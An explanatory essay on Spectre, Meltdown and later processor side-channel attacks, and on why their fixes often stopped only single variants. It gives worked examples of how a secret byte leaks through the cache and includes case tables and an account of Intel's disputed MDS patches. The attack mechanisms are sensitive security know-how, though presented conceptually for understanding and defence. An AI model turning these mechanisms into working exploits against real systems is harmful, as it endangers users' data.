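# Why Spectre kept returning: processor fixes that stopped single attacks, and the comparison with jailbreak patches

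## How processors leak data, and what separates a fix for one attack from a fix for a class

Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on computer processors, in January 2018. The attacks let a program read, without permission, data that belongs to another program or to the operating system. Neither needs a bug in the victim's software. Both exploit the way fast processors start on instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them. If the instructions turn out not to be needed, the processor throws the results away, but this discarded work, called transient execution, leaves traces behind. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) noted that the vulnerable designs come from Intel, AMD and ARM and are used in billions of devices.

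Fixes followed quickly, and so did new attacks that worked despite them. By the time Randal (2023) wrote *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, there were hundreds of papers on the subject. It therefore matters whether a fix stopped a whole class of attacks or only the one its makers had seen. Developers of language models face a similar question when they patch jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output they trained it to refuse. The processor case is older and better documented, but judging it requires some knowledge of the hardware and a few definitions.

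### Why discarded work leaves traces

A processor computes far faster than main memory can supply it with data. One value from memory can take several hundred clock cycles (the processor's basic ticks) to arrive, according to the abridged version of *Spectre Attacks* by Kocher, Horn and colleagues. Designers fill the wait in two ways. Out-of-order execution, which goes back to an algorithm Tomasulo developed in 1967, lets the processor run any instruction whose inputs are ready, even while earlier instructions are still waiting for theirs. Speculative execution lets it run past a branch, a point where the program may go one way or another, by predicting the direction from past behaviour before the deciding value has arrived. A correct prediction saves the whole wait, while a wrong one loses about as much time as idling would have. Kiriansky and Waldspurger (2018), in *Speculative Buffer Overflows*,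 call execution past conditional branches the most important performance optimisation in such processors, so turning it off would slow them considerably.

When the processor runs instructions early, it holds their results provisionally to keep programs correct. It commits the results in program order, once it has confirmed that the program reaches those instructions. If the program does not reach them, the processor drops the results and restores its registers, and no program can read the dropped values.

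However, the rollback does not undo changes to internal state that programs cannot read directly, most importantly the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A transient read pulls data into the cache, and the data stays there after the processor discards the read. A program can detect this by timing a later read, because data already in the cache arrives faster. This timing is a side channel, an unintended way to get information.

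Cache timing was an old technique by 2018. *The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, 2020) explains that it had caused limited alarm because it revealed only which addresses a program had accessed, and careful programmers could keep secrets out of their address calculations. Transient execution let attackers recover the data itself.

### One secret byte, step by step

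The standard example comes from Kocher and colleagues and takes two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

The program holds a list, `array1`, and receives the index `x` from an untrusted source. The first line checks that `x` is within the list. Suppose the list has 16 entries, and a secret byte with the value 75 is stored 2,000 bytes after the start of the list. An attacker who sends `x = 2000` should get nothing, because the check fails and the program skips the second line.

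The attacker first sends several valid values of `x`, which train the branch predictor to expect that the check will pass. The attacker then clears `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache and sends 2000. The secret byte is still in the cache because the victim has just used it. In this example, a read from the cache takes 40 cycles and a read from main memory takes 300. These numbers and the rest of the timeline are illustrative, not measured.

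| Cycle | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The processor requests `array1_size` from main memory, predicts that the check will pass, and runs ahead. |
| 40 | The secret byte, 75, arrives from the cache. |
| 45 | The processor computes 75 × 4096 = 307,200 and requests that position in `array2`. |
| 300 | `array1_size` arrives. The guess was wrong, so the processor discards `y` and restores its registers. |
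| 345 | The requested piece of `array2` arrives in the cache anyway, and stays. |

Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, and `array2` covers 256 of them, one for each value a byte can take. The attacker now reads one position in every page and times each read. The read from page 75, counting from zero, takes 40 cycles and the other 255 take 300 each, so the secret byte is 75. The positions are spread across separate pages because processors fetch neighbouring data in advance, but not across a page boundary, so a fast read in one page does not make reads in the next pages fast.

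Measurements on real machines show a similar pattern. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, ran a similar test with the value 84, timed all 256 pages, and found that only page 84 was fast. The unoptimised Spectre code of Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second with an error rate below 0.01%. In their original experiments, the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the forbidden read. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, which read private memory of the Chrome browser process that ran it. Chrome's developers had made the browser's clock coarse to frustrate timing attacks, so the researchers built their own clock from a second thread that only counted.

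Randal divides an attack of this kind into three phases. In the preparation phase, the attacker trains the predictor and arranges the cache. In the access phase, transient instructions read the secret and do something that depends on it, here requesting page 75. In the transmission phase, the secret reaches the attacker through a side channel. Others divide the same events differently, though the number of phases matters little. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) counts five phases, and *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong and Szefer, 2020) counts three, with the middle of the attack merged into one.

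An attacker can replace each phase separately, using a different predictor for the preparation, a different piece of the victim's code for the access, and almost any shared part of the processor with a measurable effect for the transmission. Randal lists seven ways to trigger the speculation and thirteen channels for getting the data out, which makes 91 possible pairs, although some may not work in practice. Kocher and colleagues anticipated such variations in January 2018, when they named mistrained return instructions and contention for arithmetic units as features that further attacks could use. They later warned, in the abridged version, that mitigations aimed narrowly at one code pattern were likely to be ineffective.

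### Spectre-type and Meltdown-type attacks

The bounds-check attack exploits the pattern history table, which predicts simple yes-or-no branches. Other branches can lead to many addresses, so the processor has to predict which one comes next. Three parts of the processor make most of these address predictions.

The branch target buffer (BTB) stores the destinations of earlier jumps. In tests by Kocher and colleagues, it looked up entries using only some bits of a jump's address, so a jump in the attacker's program could set the prediction for a different jump in the victim's. The branch history buffer (BHB) records the recent path through the program, which helps the processor choose among stored destinations. The return stack buffer (RSB) holds the addresses to which the most recent function calls should return. It has a fixed size, and Canella and colleagues note that Intel processors from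 Skylake onward fall back on the BTB when the RSB is empty.

An attacker who poisons one of these parts can send the victim's transient execution to an address they choose. That address must hold a disclosure gadget, which is existing code that leaks a secret if the processor runs it transiently. Kocher and colleagues found one in a standard Windows library, though the victim's programmers had made no mistake. It consists of two instructions. The first reads memory at an address the attacker controls, and the second accesses a location that depends on the value read.

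Meltdown works without any misprediction. An ordinary program tries to read a byte from the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, whose memory is off limits to it. The processor checks the permission, but vulnerable chips pass the byte to the following instructions before the refusal takes effect. Those instructions use the byte to select one of 256 pages, as in the example above. Lipp and colleagues describe a race between the page access and the exception that ends the attempt, and the byte leaks if the page access happens first. They read memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, and the flaw affected Intel designs going back to at least 2010.

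Canella and colleagues distinguish the two types of attack by cause. A Spectre-type attack follows a wrong prediction, and the victim computes on data it is allowed to read, but at the wrong moment and in the wrong place. A Meltdown-type attack follows a faulting instruction and crosses a boundary that the hardware should have enforced. The two types therefore need different fixes. A chip can stop Meltdown by passing on a dummy value instead of the forbidden data. AMD's processors already did this, and Intel built a comparable protection into later models. For chips already in use, operating systems removed most kernel memory from the address map of ordinary programs. This measure, known as page-table isolation, does not protect against Spectre.

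Spectre has no single part to repair. Kocher and colleagues trace it to a combination of several widely used features, each of which works as its designers intended. Canella and colleagues recall that researchers at first expected more Spectre variants but thought Meltdown was a one-off. The later Foreshadow attack changed their minds about Meltdown.

### Fixes, and three ways they fall short

A *flaw class* is all the attacks that depend on the same cause. A *variant* is one attack within the class, with its own trigger, target or side channel. An *instance fix* stops a known variant but leaves the cause in place. A *class fix* removes the cause, so it also stops variants nobody has discovered yet. Security catalogues already distinguish types from individual cases. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE entry identifies a type of vulnerability,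 while a CVE number identifies one specific vulnerability in one specific product.

In the worked example, a programmer could place a barrier instruction right after the bounds check, so that the processor waits for the result of the check before continuing. This is an instance fix because it protects only that one line of code. A class fix for mispredicted branches would be to build a processor that never runs past an undecided branch, but it would be much slower.

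Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, set a similar standard for patches in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021). Stone considers a patch complete only if it is correct, allowing no further exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive, covering every place and variant that needs it. Vendors often fell short by blocking only the path that the demonstration attack had used. Of the 24 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available) detected in 2020, six were close relatives of flaws already public. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 zero-days were variants of previously patched flaws (Stone, 2022). Ordinary software thus has the same trouble as processors. Her cases also show that "the fix failed" can mean three different things.

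An *incomplete fix* does not fully stop the attack that prompted it. In September 2019 attackers were exploiting a memory flaw in Internet Explorer. Microsoft issued a patch, but Stone reports that code demonstrating the flaw still worked on patched computers. Processor fixes can fail in the same way. Randal notes that even a correctly placed barrier may let secrets through because of race conditions inside a particular chip.

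A *sidestep* is a new attack that reaches the same weakness by a route the fix did not cover. In one of Stone's cases, attackers could make a Windows helper program for printing copy memory for them by sending it a message of type 0x75. A later attack got essentially the same copy with type 0x6D. Among processor attacks, Kiriansky and Waldspurger replaced the transient read in the bounds-check example with a transient write. They considered this a minor variant because it uses the same opening, but the write version would still get past any tool that protects only the read pattern. This is a practical danger, since Kocher and colleagues report that Microsoft's C compiler inserted barriers only where it recognised a known bad pattern, and missed many vulnerable ones.

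A *sibling flaw* is a separate defect with the same kind of cause, in a part that the fix never addressed. In 2019 a researcher reported that a component of Chrome's media code kept a reference to an object after it was gone. In April 2020 a similar leftover reference was found in Chrome's Android audio decoder, and this one was reported as exploited. Stone concedes that one could argue the earlier bug was not a variant of the later one, only a sign that this code handled object lifetimes badly. In processors, the equivalent flaw is in the predictor that guesses whether a read depends on an earlier, unfinished write. When it guesses wrong, the read returns stale data, which can then leak. This flaw doesn't involve a branch, so repairs to branch prediction do not fix it.

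The three failures reflect differently on the people who wrote the fix. An incomplete fix is faulty work. A sibling flaw may not mean the fix was faulty, though it suggests that nobody searched the neighbouring parts. A sidestep is the strongest evidence that a fix missed the cause, because the fix did what its makers tested it for and attackers could still reach the weakness.

### How wide is the class?

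Whether a fix counts as a class fix depends on how broadly one defines the class. A change that made return prediction perfectly safe would be a class fix if the class is "mispredicted returns", but an instance fix if the class is "all speculation on secrets", because the bounds-check attack would still work. Similarly, a later attack through conditional branches would be a sibling flaw under the narrow definition and a sidestep under the wide one. Only an incomplete fix keeps its label under both definitions, because it fails against the attack it was designed to stop.

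Experts have disagreed about how to classify attacks. Canella and colleagues presented an attack on special bounds-checking instructions as a new Meltdown-type attack because it follows an exception and involves no prediction. Intel, in *More Information on Transient Execution Findings*, replied that the barriers already recommended for bounds checks also stop this attack, however a program performs the check. Both can be right, since the researchers sorted attacks by cause and Intel sorted them by remedy. Sorting by cause helps expose misleading names. An attack first published as "Spectre variant 1.2" follows a page fault, so Canella and colleagues reclassified it as a Meltdown-type attack, against which defences against misprediction would not be expected to help.

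Intel's *Refined Speculative Execution Terminology* offers another way to classify attacks, by the location of the disclosure gadget, which may be in the attacker's own domain, in the victim's, or in a sandbox that the attacker controls inside the victim's. Under that scheme, better isolation between programs could be a class fix for attacks across domains but do nothing against a malicious script inside a browser process. MITRE's *CWE-1420*, the catalogue entry for transient execution, is a broad weakness with three narrower ones beneath it, which cover secrets left in shared structures, wrongly forwarded data, and predictor state that programs share. MITRE asks users to file a flaw under the broad entry only if none of the narrower ones fits.

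Vendors' controls also tend to be narrow. Intel (2026) documents one set of controls for reads that run ahead of earlier writes and another for the predictor that forwards written data early. Each set can secure its own predictor without changing the others. The only approach Randal found that eliminates every variant of Spectre is to remove speculation altogether.

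## Case reports on forbidden reads: Meltdown, Foreshadow, MDS and Downfall

Meltdown-type flaws should be easier to fix than Spectre, because the hardware clearly breaks its own rules when it passes on data that a program has no permission to read. Yet Intel and operating system makers had to issue new fixes for such leaks in 2018, 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. Each fix depended on an assumption about where secret data could be and how an attacker could reach it. In most cases the fix worked as intended, and the next attack succeeded because the assumption was wrong.

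### Page-table isolation

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The processor looks these up in a page table to find the physical location, and each entry also holds permission bits. Before 2018, the common operating systems listed the kernel's memory in every program's table and relied on a single permission bit to keep the program out. This saved them from switching tables each time a program called the kernel. The kernel's entries mapped all physical memory on Linux and Apple's OS X, and a large part of it on Windows, so that bit protected nearly everything in memory.

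Meltdown got past the permission bit because, according to *Fallout* (2019), the processor deferred checking it. Lipp and colleagues used the attack to read passwords saved in the Firefox browser. They also ran it inside a container, a lightweight form of isolation that cheaper hosting companies use to separate customers, and read the memory of another container on the same machine.

Gruss and colleagues had already developed page-table isolation, under the name KAISER, to stop programs from finding out where the kernel is in memory. It gives each process two page tables. The processor uses the full one while the kernel runs and one that omits almost all kernel memory while the program runs. A forbidden read then has no address translation, so the processor has no data to pass on. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that this stopped the leak on Linux, and the makers of Windows, Linux and OS X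 prepared their own versions before the public announcement. A few kilobytes of kernel memory, including the code that handles interrupts, had to stay in both tables and remained exposed.

The measure left the processor unchanged, so instructions could still run after a forbidden read. The measure relied on the assumption that data without a valid page table entry was out of reach.

### Foreshadow

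That assumption lasted until 14 August 2018, when two teams published Foreshadow, which Intel calls L1 Terminal Fault. The teams had independently reported it to Intel in January.

A page-table entry has a "present" bit. When the operating system moves a page of memory to disk, it clears this bit, but the rest of the entry may still contain a physical address. Affected Intel processors stopped the translation at the cleared bit and prepared a fault, but meanwhile sent the leftover address to the first-level (L1) cache, the small store closest to the core. If the cache held data for that address, the transient instructions that followed received it. Page-table isolation could not prevent this because the attack needed an invalid entry.

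Foreshadow exposed more than kernel memory. In a cloud, many customers' virtual machines (simulated computers) share one real processor, and each virtual machine's operating system writes its own page tables. An attacker could therefore put any address into an absent entry, and the processor skipped the second translation that normally confines the virtual machine. Foreshadow also read SGX enclaves, memory regions that Intel designed to be secret even from the operating system. *ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary read of an enclave from outside returns a dummy value. When the present bit was cleared, the read faulted instead, and the real data leaked.

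Each target got its own fix. For ordinary programs, operating systems began to invert the address bits in absent page-table entries. This turns a low address into a very high one, where the machine has no memory, so the cache has no data to return. Inversion did not stop attacks from a virtual machine that writes its own tables, so the host software flushed the L1 cache before it let a guest run on the core. Updated microcode, the low-level processor instructions that the manufacturer can replace, also flushed the cache when a program left an enclave.

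Foreshadow is best described as a sidestep of page-table isolation. It exploited the same weakness as Meltdown, a faulting read that still delivers data from the L1 cache, but did so through page-table entries marked not present, which the fix had not covered. For enclaves, it could arguably be called a "sibling flaw", because page-table isolation was never meant to protect them.

### The MDS attacks

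Flushing the L1 cache protects only secrets held in that cache. Three days after Foreshadow became public, a team at the security company Bitdefender reported to Intel that it could bypass the new mitigation, and the researcher Volodymyr Pikhur reported another bypass eight days later. These dates come from *MDS*, a website where VUSec, the security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, documents its own attacks. A team at Graz University of Technology had reported a related leak in March 2018, and VUSec reported its attack RIDL in September. Intel grouped all of these as microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), and they became public on 14 May 2019 under the names RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout.

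The attacks read small buffers inside the core. Fill buffers hold data on its way to the L1 cache, load ports receive data that a program reads, and the store buffer holds data a program has written that has not yet reached the cache. Many Intel processors also have hyperthreading, which lets two programs run on one core at the same time and share these buffers.

Suppose a victim and an attacker share a core in this way. The victim reads a password beginning with K, which computers store as the number 75, and that number passes through a fill buffer. The attacker attempts a read that the processor cannot complete the first time, for example because of a fault. Before retrying, the processor supplies the contents of an old buffer entry, here 75. The attacker's next instruction uses that number to access page 75 of an array, and timing reveals which page it accessed, as in the Spectre example.

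Schwarz and colleagues could not establish why the processor does this. They suspected that, to save time, it matches buffer entries on only part of the address and so picks up an entry that belongs to an earlier read. Their experiments neither confirmed nor refuted this, and Intel had published almost nothing about the fill buffer. They observed the leak only on Intel processors and considered it an implementation fault, like Meltdown, rather than a fault in the underlying design, like Spectre.

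A Meltdown attacker chooses an address and reads its contents, while a ZombieLoad attacker gets whatever data the core happens to be loading, in no useful order. In conference slides on ZombieLoad, Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues (2019) show how to order the bytes by also taking samples that overlap two neighboring bytes. If one byte of a key is D2 in hexadecimal and the next is 1C, the overlapping sample is 21, the last digit of the first byte followed by the first digit of the second. These samples help the attacker work out which of the collected bytes belong next to each other. The researchers recovered encryption keys this way, including one that protects data stored by an enclave.

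In VUSec's simpler demonstration, the attacker repeatedly tried to log in to a Linux machine. Each attempt made the machine read its password file, which passed the file's contents through the buffers again. The first version took 24 hours to recover the administrator's scrambled password. VUSec also ran RIDL in JavaScript, inside the engine that Firefox uses, and leaked a string from another process.

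Fallout reads the store buffer and lets the attacker choose what to leak. It exposed data that the kernel had just written. VUSec found that Intel's Coffee Lake Refresh processors, which had a hardware fix for Meltdown, were more vulnerable to Fallout than older ones.

ZombieLoad and RIDL got around the L1 flush by reading the same data from a fill buffer. ZombieLoad reported that its leak worked identically for Foreshadow, which undermined mitigations that relied on the flush. Fallout was a sibling flaw because it leaked data from the store buffer, which none of the earlier fixes covered.

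Intel responded with microcode that made an old instruction, VERW, also overwrite the affected buffers. Operating systems ran it before they passed the core to a less trusted program. Overwriting doesn't help while two programs run on the core at the same time, so both groups that discovered the flaws recommended turning off hyperthreading. Intel did not recommend that for everyone. It was also selling new processors that it described as immune to MDS.

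### Three failures of buffer clearing

The new arrangement relied on three assumptions: that VERW emptied the buffers, that the buffers stayed empty until the next program ran, and that the new processors did not need the procedure. By January 2020 researchers had shown that each was wrong on at least some chips.

The clearing itself was faulty. Red Hat's *Intel November 2019 Microcode Update* (2019) explains that bits 16 to 31 and 48 to 63 returned to their previous values shortly after the VERW instruction cleared them, so half of a 64-bit word could survive. van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues (2019), in *Addendum 1 to RIDL*, described the same bug as clearing the buffers with stale and possibly sensitive data. They saw it on several of their test machines, while Intel attributed it to one family of desktop and laptop chips. Software sequences that Intel had published as an alternative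 cleared the buffers correctly, but more slowly. Red Hat considered the remaining leak much less reliable than the original attacks. The fix was still clearly incomplete, since VERW was meant to stop this attack.

The new chips were still vulnerable because of TSX, an Intel feature that lets a program bundle several memory operations so that either all take effect or none do. If something interferes, the processor aborts the bundle and undoes it. The attacker removes data from the cache and then reads it inside a bundle, which triggers an abort. Instructions already under way keep running for a moment, and the read picks up old buffer contents. Intel named this TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA), and the Graz team called it ZombieLoad variant 2. Lipp and colleagues had already used TSX to suppress Meltdown's exceptions, which made that attack about four times faster.

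TAA became public on 12 November 2019. It worked on Cascade Lake, a server processor Intel had released that April. According to ZDNet's *Intel's Cascade Lake CPUs impacted by new Zombieload v2 attack*, it was supposed to be the company's first with hardware protection against such attacks. Cyberus Technology, whose engineers helped discover the flaw, lists all recent Intel processors with TSX as vulnerable in *TSX Asynchronous Abort*. TAA was also the fastest form of ZombieLoad, leaking 39.66 kilobytes per second in tests by Schwarz and colleagues, compared with 5.30 and 7.73 for the other two variants. A student at VUSec used it to cut the password attack from 24 hours to 30 seconds, and another student later cut it to 4 seconds.

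Intel states that TAA affects the same internal structures as MDS. The attack therefore reached a known weakness through a new trigger, sidestepping the hardware fix. Intel responded with microcode that lets the operating system switch TSX off. Intel also made VERW clear the buffers on the supposedly immune chips that received this control.

The third failure was that cleared buffers filled up again. The L1 cache evicts older data to make room, and modified data passes through a fill buffer on the way out. After the operating system cleared the buffers, an attacker could force the victim's data out of the cache and then sample it. Stephan van Schaik, by then at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues published the attack as CacheOut on 27 January 2020. Intel calls it L1D Eviction Sampling. PC Perspective's *CacheOut is the Latest Speculative Execution Threat for Intel Processors* (2020)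 quotes Intel's explanation that the attack combines eviction with the sampling methods of MDS or TAA. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could select the data to leak rather than wait for it to appear.

CacheOut is also a sidestep, because the secret can reappear in the buffer even if VERW works perfectly. CDRinfo's *Intel Discloses New Processor Vulnerabilities* (2020) reports Intel's claim that the flaw had little or no effect on virtual machines whose hosts had installed the Foreshadow mitigations. Those hosts already flushed the whole L1 cache, which left nothing to evict. The 2018 fix stopped an attack that nobody had yet published, because it removed the data rather than blocking one way to read it.

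Intel had no microcode ready for CacheOut on the day of disclosure and promised it for a later release. Several related attacks followed within months:

- **Vector Register Sampling**, also disclosed in January 2020, leaked values from the wide registers that processors use for bulk calculations, even if a program had never stored them in memory. VUSec needed to change only one line of an earlier attack program.
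- **Snoop-assisted L1 data sampling**, in March, took modified data while the cache was answering a request from elsewhere in the processor. Intel's *Snoop-Assisted L1 Data Sampling* notes that the request has to hit the cache in exactly the right clock cycle.
- **Load Value Injection**, also in March, reversed the direction of the leak. The attacker planted a value in a buffer, and the victim's own faulting read picked it up.
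- **CrossTalk**, in June, leaked data between different cores, including output of the processor's random number generator.

### Downfall and Register File Data Sampling

Daniel Moghimi, who had co-written ZombieLoad before moving to Google, published Downfall in August 2023. Existing fixes cleared a list of known buffers or, on newer chips, prevented leaks from them in hardware. Both approaches relied on the list being complete.

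Downfall exploited gather, an instruction that collects values from scattered places in memory into one wide register. To do this quickly, affected processors use an internal buffer shared with other programs on the same core. When a gather runs transiently, it can pass leftover contents of that buffer to the next instructions. TechRepublic's *Downfall Vulnerability Affects Millions of Intel CPUs With Strong Data Leak Impact* says the attack exposes internal hardware registers to software, and lists sixth- to eleventh-generation Intel Core processors as affected. The later of these generations already had hardware fixes for Meltdown. Encryption keys were at risk because programs commonly use the same wide registers to encrypt data.

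Intel's microcode update for Downfall stopped transient instructions from using the result of a gather. Downfall counts as a sibling flaw because the MDS fixes did not cover the gather buffer. There had been a warning three and a half years earlier, when Vector Register Sampling leaked contents of wide registers, and Intel rated its severity 2.8 out of 10.

In March 2024 Intel disclosed Register File Data Sampling, another sibling flaw. It affects the company's Atom cores, small low-power cores that also work alongside larger ones in many desktop and laptop chips. Earlier repairs had largely left out this type of core. Old values from integer, floating-point and vector registers could leak to another program, although the attacker could not choose which ones. The mistaken assumption was that a core without the MDS flaws needed no clearing between programs. Intel's fix extended VERW to overwrite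 the leftover register contents, so operating systems could reuse the procedure they had introduced in 2019.

| Attack | Fix in force | Assumption that failed | Data exposed | Next fix | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, August 2018 | Page-table isolation | Data without a valid table entry is out of reach | L1 cache contents, including enclaves and other virtual machines | Inverted entries, L1 flush | Sidestep |
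| RIDL and ZombieLoad, May 2019 | L1 flush | Secrets leak only from the L1 cache | Data passing through fill buffers and load ports | Buffer clearing with VERW | Sidestep |
| Fallout, May 2019 | Page-table isolation, hardware fix for Meltdown | Pending writes are private | Recent kernel writes | Buffer clearing with VERW | Sibling flaw |
| Faulty clearing, November 2019 | Buffer clearing | VERW empties the buffers | Parts of old buffer contents | Corrected microcode | Incomplete fix |
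| TAA, November 2019 | Hardware fix for MDS | New chips need no clearing | Same buffers as MDS | TSX off, or buffer clearing | Sidestep |
| CacheOut, January 2020 | Buffer clearing | Cleared buffers stay clean | Modified data evicted from the L1 cache | Further microcode | Sidestep |
| Downfall, August 2023 | Buffer clearing, hardware fixes | The list of leaking buffers is complete | Contents of wide registers | Microcode that blocks transient use of gather results | Sibling flaw |
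| Register File Data Sampling, March 2024 | No clearing on many Atom cores | Cores without MDS flaws leave nothing behind | Old register values | VERW extended to registers | Sibling flaw |

Only one of the eight rows describes a fix that failed at its own task. Treating each buffer as its own class, however, would reclassify some of the sidesteps as sibling flaws. The table cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because fixes that have held do not produce case reports and so do not appear in it.

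### Did Intel fix MDS piecemeal?

VUSec argued in November 2019 that Intel blocked the particular attack programs it received instead of looking for the cause. The group described a "piecemeal (variant-by-variant) mitigation approach" and predicted that such flaws would not disappear soon.

On 29 September 2018 VUSec sent Intel a set of working attack programs, including one for TAA, and Intel paid a bounty. The researchers say that Intel asked them no technical questions and that they first saw its full plan on 10 May 2019, four days before publication. They downloaded the new microcode the same day and found that it did not stop everything they had reported. On 13 May Intel asked them to keep quiet about the remaining problems until November, and they removed the relevant passages from their paper. In July Intel told them that its security team had overlooked the programs sent in September.

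The November update did not stop all the leaks. VUSec had tested Intel's latest microcode on 25 October and still saw leaks, using programs it had given the company in May. This led to a third period of secrecy, which ended with the disclosures of January 2020. VUSec said that it had shown leaks of evicted data in its original paper and had then spent months trying to convince Intel that they were real. *ZombieLoad Attack*, the Graz team's website, supports part of this account, because it shows that the team reported the eviction leak on 16 May 2019, two days after the first fixes came out.

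The dispute reached the general press on 12 November, when Zetter (2019) reported in *The New York Times* that Intel had implied in May that all the problems were solved. Cristiano Giuffrida of VUSec told her that Intel's public message had been "everything is fixed", and that "we knew that was not accurate". According to Zetter, the November patch would fix everything Intel had indicated was fixed in May, but it did not fix everything Intel knew about. Intel's spokeswoman Leigh Rosenwald acknowledged that neither patch covered all of the researchers' submissions, but said that they "greatly reduce" the risk, according to Android Central's *Intel's major chip flaw still hasn't been fixed*. VUSec's *Much ado about RIDL* (2019) called the update "a new set of insufficient patches".

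Intel conceded on its security blog that "some amount of data could still be inferred" (quoted in Digital Trends' *Intel CPUs attacked again as ZombieLoad V2 exploit rises from Spectre's grave*) and promised further microcode. The company defended its conduct in a statement to Engadget's *Intel fixes CPU security flaw it said was patched in May (updated)* (2019), saying that it takes all potential vulnerabilities seriously, whoever finds them, and works with all parties to have mitigations in place before disclosure. The statement did not address the charge that Intel fixed the demonstrated attacks rather than their causes.

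Intel also pointed Engadget to comments by Daniel Gruss, a member of the ZombieLoad team, who said that Intel had taken concerns "very seriously" and had improved its approach "substantially" over the previous year. His view carries some weight because his team had gone through the same disclosure process. Intel had funded both the Graz team and part of VUSec's work, so funding does not explain why the two groups judged the company differently.

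Intel's *Side Channel Vulnerability, Microarchitectural Data Sampling Advisory, SA-00233* credits the discovery of MDS to the company's own researchers and partners, and says outside reports came later. VUSec says Intel told it that the company had not found TAA or the eviction leak internally. Both statements can be true, in which case Intel knew of the general problem early and still missed two forms of it that outsiders had shown it.

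The facts largely support VUSec's complaint. Intel admitted that the patches were partial, Red Hat described the clearing bug in detail, and a one-line change to a known attack program required a new advisory. The word "piecemeal" fits the hardware repairs best, since Cascade Lake blocked some triggers of the leak and not others. It is less fair to buffer clearing, because VERW wiped several buffers at once, whatever trigger an attacker used, and Intel could later extend it to TAA and to registers. Outsiders cannot judge how much Intel's engineers understood about the cause, because the company has not published its analysis of the fill buffer in the detail that Schwarz and colleagues would have needed to test their hypothesis.

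### The remedy in hardware, and why it did not end the leaks

Lipp and colleagues described a hardware fix in their first paper, in which the processor would finish the permission check before fetching the data. They expected this to slow every memory access and suggested a faster variant. The kernel would occupy the upper half of the address range and programs the lower half, so the processor could determine from the address alone whether access was forbidden.

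AMD's chips show that a processor can be fast without Meltdown's flaw. Lipp and colleagues tried their attack on several AMD and ARM processors and could not read kernel memory on any of them. In a simpler test on the same machines, instructions after an exception did leave a trace in the cache, so the AMD chips were executing instructions past the exception. The attack failed on them because AMD's design withholds the forbidden data from those instructions, though the researchers thought at the time that a faster version might succeed. Foreshadow did not work on AMD chips either, and VUSec found no sign that RIDL or Fallout affected AMD or ARM.

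This is good evidence that a hardware rule can remove a cause of leaks from an entire line of processors, even if nobody knows the variants in advance, but the rule covers only that cause. In July 2023 Tavis Ormandy of Google published Zenbleed, in which AMD's Zen 2 processors leaked old contents of wide registers after a misprediction. In 2025 AMD disclosed other leaks in its processors, the Transient Scheduler Attacks.

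Intel announced its own hardware protection soon after Meltdown. In March 2018, some analysts expected companies to buy the new chips for their safety (Pressman, 2018). Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, expected a negligible effect on sales and described the change as one of the company's constant improvements. The new chips resisted Meltdown, but many were vulnerable to TAA, and TechTarget reported the CacheOut team's finding that some of the latest Meltdown-resistant models remained vulnerable even with every patch installed.

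Checking permissions first stops the original Meltdown, in which the attacker asks for a forbidden address. It doesn't stop the MDS attacks, because they don't depend on a late permission check. In ZombieLoad, the attacker can ask for an address that the program is allowed to read. The check succeeds, but the processor then supplies the wrong data because an old buffer entry carries no record of which program it belongs to. Schwarz and colleagues compared this to a familiar software bug in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up.

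Such a read does not have to cause an error visible to the operating system. The processor sometimes has to repeat a read for internal reasons, such as updating a marker in the page table. Schwarz and colleagues call these events microarchitectural faults. They give an attacker the same brief window as a real fault, even after a repair that makes the processor handle forbidden reads correctly.

Fixes for one kind of fault have the same limit. Van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel's hardware repairs for page faults did not stop leaks through alignment faults, which occur when data does not start at an address the instruction accepts. Intel's newest chips at the time appeared to block those leaks, but an aborted TSX transaction still leaked data on them. The designers had blocked only some of the events that start the leak.

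A wider rule would cover all of these cases by barring later instructions from using a value until the processor has confirmed that the program may read it and that it is the value the program asked for. Intel's microcode for Downfall comes close to that rule, but only for the gather instruction.

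## Case reports on software protection of branches: retpoline to Inception

Spectre-type attacks, which exploit wrong predictions, needed a different kind of fix. Nobody could replace the branch predictors in chips already sold, so from January 2018 engineers rewrote the jumps in operating system kernels to stop the processor from acting on predictions an attacker could have planted. By August 2023 researchers had defeated three of these rewrites.

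### Retpoline

Paul Turner of Google proposed retpoline on 4 January 2018 to protect indirect jumps. The program looks up the destination of an indirect jump as it runs, and the processor predicts that destination from the branch target buffer (BTB). Retpoline replaces each indirect jump with a return instruction. The name combines "return" and "trampoline".

The method, which Turner explains in *Retpoline*, works because the processor keeps two copies of each return address. When a program calls a function, one copy goes onto the stack, a region of ordinary memory that the program can edit. The other goes into the return stack buffer (RSB), which the program cannot see. The processor predicts from the RSB and later checks the prediction against the stack. Suppose a program needs to jump to address 9000:

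1. The program calls a short helper routine. The address just after the call, say 500, goes onto the stack and into the RSB. The code at 500 is a loop that does nothing.
2. The helper overwrites the stack copy with 9000. The RSB still contains 500.
3. The helper executes a return. The processor predicts 500 and runs the empty loop transiently.
4. The true address, 9000, arrives from the stack. The processor discards the loop's work and continues at 9000.

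Even if an attacker has filled the BTB with poisoned entries, the processor does not use it for this jump. However, the processor always mispredicts the destination and has to wait for the real address. In Turner's tests on Intel chips, a retpoline took as long, to within a few cycles, as an ordinary indirect jump with prediction switched off. Compilers can recover some of the lost time by adding code that first checks for the most likely destination and, if it matches, jumps there directly.

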